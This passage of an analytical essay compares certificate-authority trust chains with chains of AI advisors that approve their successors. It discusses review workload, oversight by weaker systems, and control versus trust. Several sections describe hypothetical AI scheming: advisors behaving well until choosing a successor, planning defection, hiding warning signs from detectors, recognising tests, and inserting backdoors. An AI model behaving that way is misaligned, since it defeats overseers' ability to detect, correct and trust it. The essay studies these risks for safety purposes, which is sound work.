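The last rule is that Alice, the original anchor, should be able to check later advisors directly instead of relying on each one's report about the next. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) offers a way to estimate how much work this checking takes, using promise theory, which models cooperation between agents that can make promises only about their own behaviour.

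Burgess gives the example of a delivery that passes from a supplier to a customer through N intermediaries. If each party deals only with its neighbours, the supplier can't tell whether the first intermediary has misreported what the second promised. Ruling this out requires further promises between parties that aren't neighbours. Burgess finds that the effort needed for full assurance grows with the square of N, and that with minimal trust every agent has to make promises to every other agent. He thinks people often choose to trust because tracking and verifying everyone is too much work.

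In Alice's chain, the number of relationships that somebody has to check depends on the arrangement:

| Advisors between Alice and the last one | Neighbours only | Neighbours, plus Alice checks every advisor | Every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 10 | 11 | 21 | 66 |
| 20 | 21 | 41 | 231 |

Checking every pair of advisors soon becomes impractical, and it would add little if they share the same faults. If Alice checks the advisors directly, the work only about doubles, and she catches an advisor that misreports its successor. The rule therefore still applies despite Burgess's result, as long as she doesn't aim for full assurance.

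The harder problem is that each check takes more effort than the last. If each new advisor takes 50% longer to check than the one before, the tenth takes about 38 times as long as the first.

Reviewing more decisions can also make Alice a worse reviewer. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 recommendations are dangerous, and that software sends her the 100 most suspicious, which include 16 of the dangerous ones. If she is fresh and catches 95% of those 16, about five of the 20 get through. If she reviews all 1,000 and is so tired that she catches only half of the dangerous ones, ten get through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds, in a mathematical model of a reviewer who tires, that sending the reviewer everything is less safe than sending a selection. This result follows from the model's assumption about fatigue, and nobody has yet fitted the model to data on real people.

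Alice also needs to stay able to check. Tomašev and colleagues expect that people who handle only rare, difficult cases will lose the skill that routine work gave them. They suggest giving people some tasks that an AI system could do. This would slow the pharmacy down a little but keep its pharmacists in practice.

### Exact checks and uncertain judgments

Software can check a signature in a fraction of a second, and everyone who does the calculation gets the same answer. Bhatia and Neuman argue that there is a definite answer to whether an agent stayed within its budget and used only permitted tools, but that any judgment of whether it did what the user wanted remains an estimate, even after it has acted. They therefore consider it misleading to call an agent's understanding of a user's intent "verified", and want systems to report the two results separately.

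This difference is smaller than it looks, because exact checks never covered what mattered most about a CA, which was whether it was careful. Every signature in eMudhra's chain was valid even though its private keys were small enough to guess. Browser makers have always had to judge a CA's care from audits and incident reports, and a chain of AI advisors needs the same kind of judgment.

But once someone thought to test eMudhra's keys, nobody could dispute the result. An advisor's bad judgment seldom leaves such clear proof. Alice might see that patients did slightly worse under Advisor 2 but be unable to tell whether the advice or a bad winter caused it.

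Weaker systems can usefully oversee a stronger one when the outcomes of its actions are visible. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a method that combines several weaker overseers' objections to a stronger agent's actions and adjusts its strictness as results come in. With a target violation rate of 10%, the actual rate was 10.9% in one set of tests and 9.7% in another, in which the agent was instructed to hide software vulnerabilities. The mathematical guarantee assumes that the system sees exactly how each step turned out. In many real settings, that information arrives rarely or comes from another fallible judge.

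Tomašev and colleagues would divide each task until somebody can check every part. A commenter on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* objected that safe parts don't generally make a safe whole. For example, a schedule of individually correct prescriptions can contain two drugs that are dangerous together. Dividing the work helps Alice find errors within the parts, but somebody still has to judge the combination.

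### Advisors with aims of their own

Unlike a key, an AI advisor might have aims of its own. It might favour successors that share its faults, or behave well only until it gets to choose one. The people who run CAs have aims too. They cut corners to save money, and WoSign backdated certificates. The certificate system handles this by threatening to remove CAs, which would put them out of business. A similar threat might influence an AI company, but there is little reason to assume it would influence the model.

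Redwood assumes that developers have separately made sure that the first systems they defer to aren't scheming, meaning secretly working against them. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* treats scheming as the main problem for people to solve. It describes a hypothetical system that does its assigned tasks safely while planning to defect when it gets to create its successor, and suggests that developers might be able to detect this reasoning.

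Another commenter asked what developers should do after detecting a faulty model. Training the model until the warning signs disappear may teach it to hide them. A third suggested using the detector only to reject models, then training a new one by a different method. That is safer because the training never rewards a model for fooling the detector, but developers who reject enough models could still end up with one that fools it by chance. Alice can apply the same rule by keeping her test for faulty models secret and never using it to train an advisor.

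### Successors more capable than their judges

Authority can only stay the same or narrow as it passes down a certificate chain, but in a chain of AI advisors, each system is usually more capable than the one that approved it. One commenter compared such a chain to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140.

The author conceded that the people at the start of the chain couldn't control the systems at the end, but argued that people could still trust those systems. In his example, an AI system that reliably simulates an expert doing three months of work builds one that can do six months' work, which builds one that can do a year's. Each step is small, so each system mainly has to check that the next isn't faking good behaviour.

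Christianson made the same distinction between control and trust, using an example from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. If a psychopath is shackled to the wall, Alice may feel safe in the room with him, but she doesn't trust him. Limits on an AI system's permissions work like the shackles. Authority can therefore keep narrowing while ability rises, as long as the system can't get past the software that enforces the limits. If it can, Alice has to rely on trusting the system itself.

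Rising ability doesn't always favour the system under review. In the game where one model hides a backdoor in a program, Engels and colleagues found that stronger models won more often because they produced more working backdoors. These were no harder to spot than the working backdoors from weaker models. In the debates, judges improved with general ability, while debaters' success stayed about the same. Redwood recommends handing over to systems only slightly more capable than the work requires, because weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme.

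A more capable advisor might find and correct its predecessor's mistakes, whereas an intermediate CA can't repair the root above it. Redwood's basin requires this kind of correction. Redwood is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, and guesses, without experimental evidence, that systems with a good start would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead over rivals.

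### New conditions, and advice already taken

A genuine certificate means the same thing everywhere, but an advisor that passed its tests on adult patients may fail in a children's ward. CAs change after approval, so browser makers require them to pass an independent audit every year, and certificates expire. Alice can also make an advisor's approval expire and repeat the tests on recent cases.

Repeating tests doesn't help with conditions that haven't yet arisen. Redwood thinks ordinary changes over time are unlikely, on their own, to make careful tests badly misleading. It is more worried about systems that recognise a test, and about attackers who tamper with training data or take over a system after testing. It also acknowledges a very large gap between any test and a real handover.

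Finally, withdrawing a certificate doesn't undo what people did while they trusted it. The Iranian users whose connections passed through DigiNotar's false certificate couldn't make their messages private again. With advisors, the damage may also continue after the withdrawal, because patients may still be taking the doses Advisor 2 approved.

Bhatia and Neuman would therefore require more confidence from an agent the harder its action is to reverse. They also suspect that if mistakes were easy to undo, developers would let agents guess more often, though they haven't measured this. To discourage such guessing, they want every reversal to count against the agent's reputation, even when nobody was harmed. Alice could do the same with each dose that a pharmacist has to correct.
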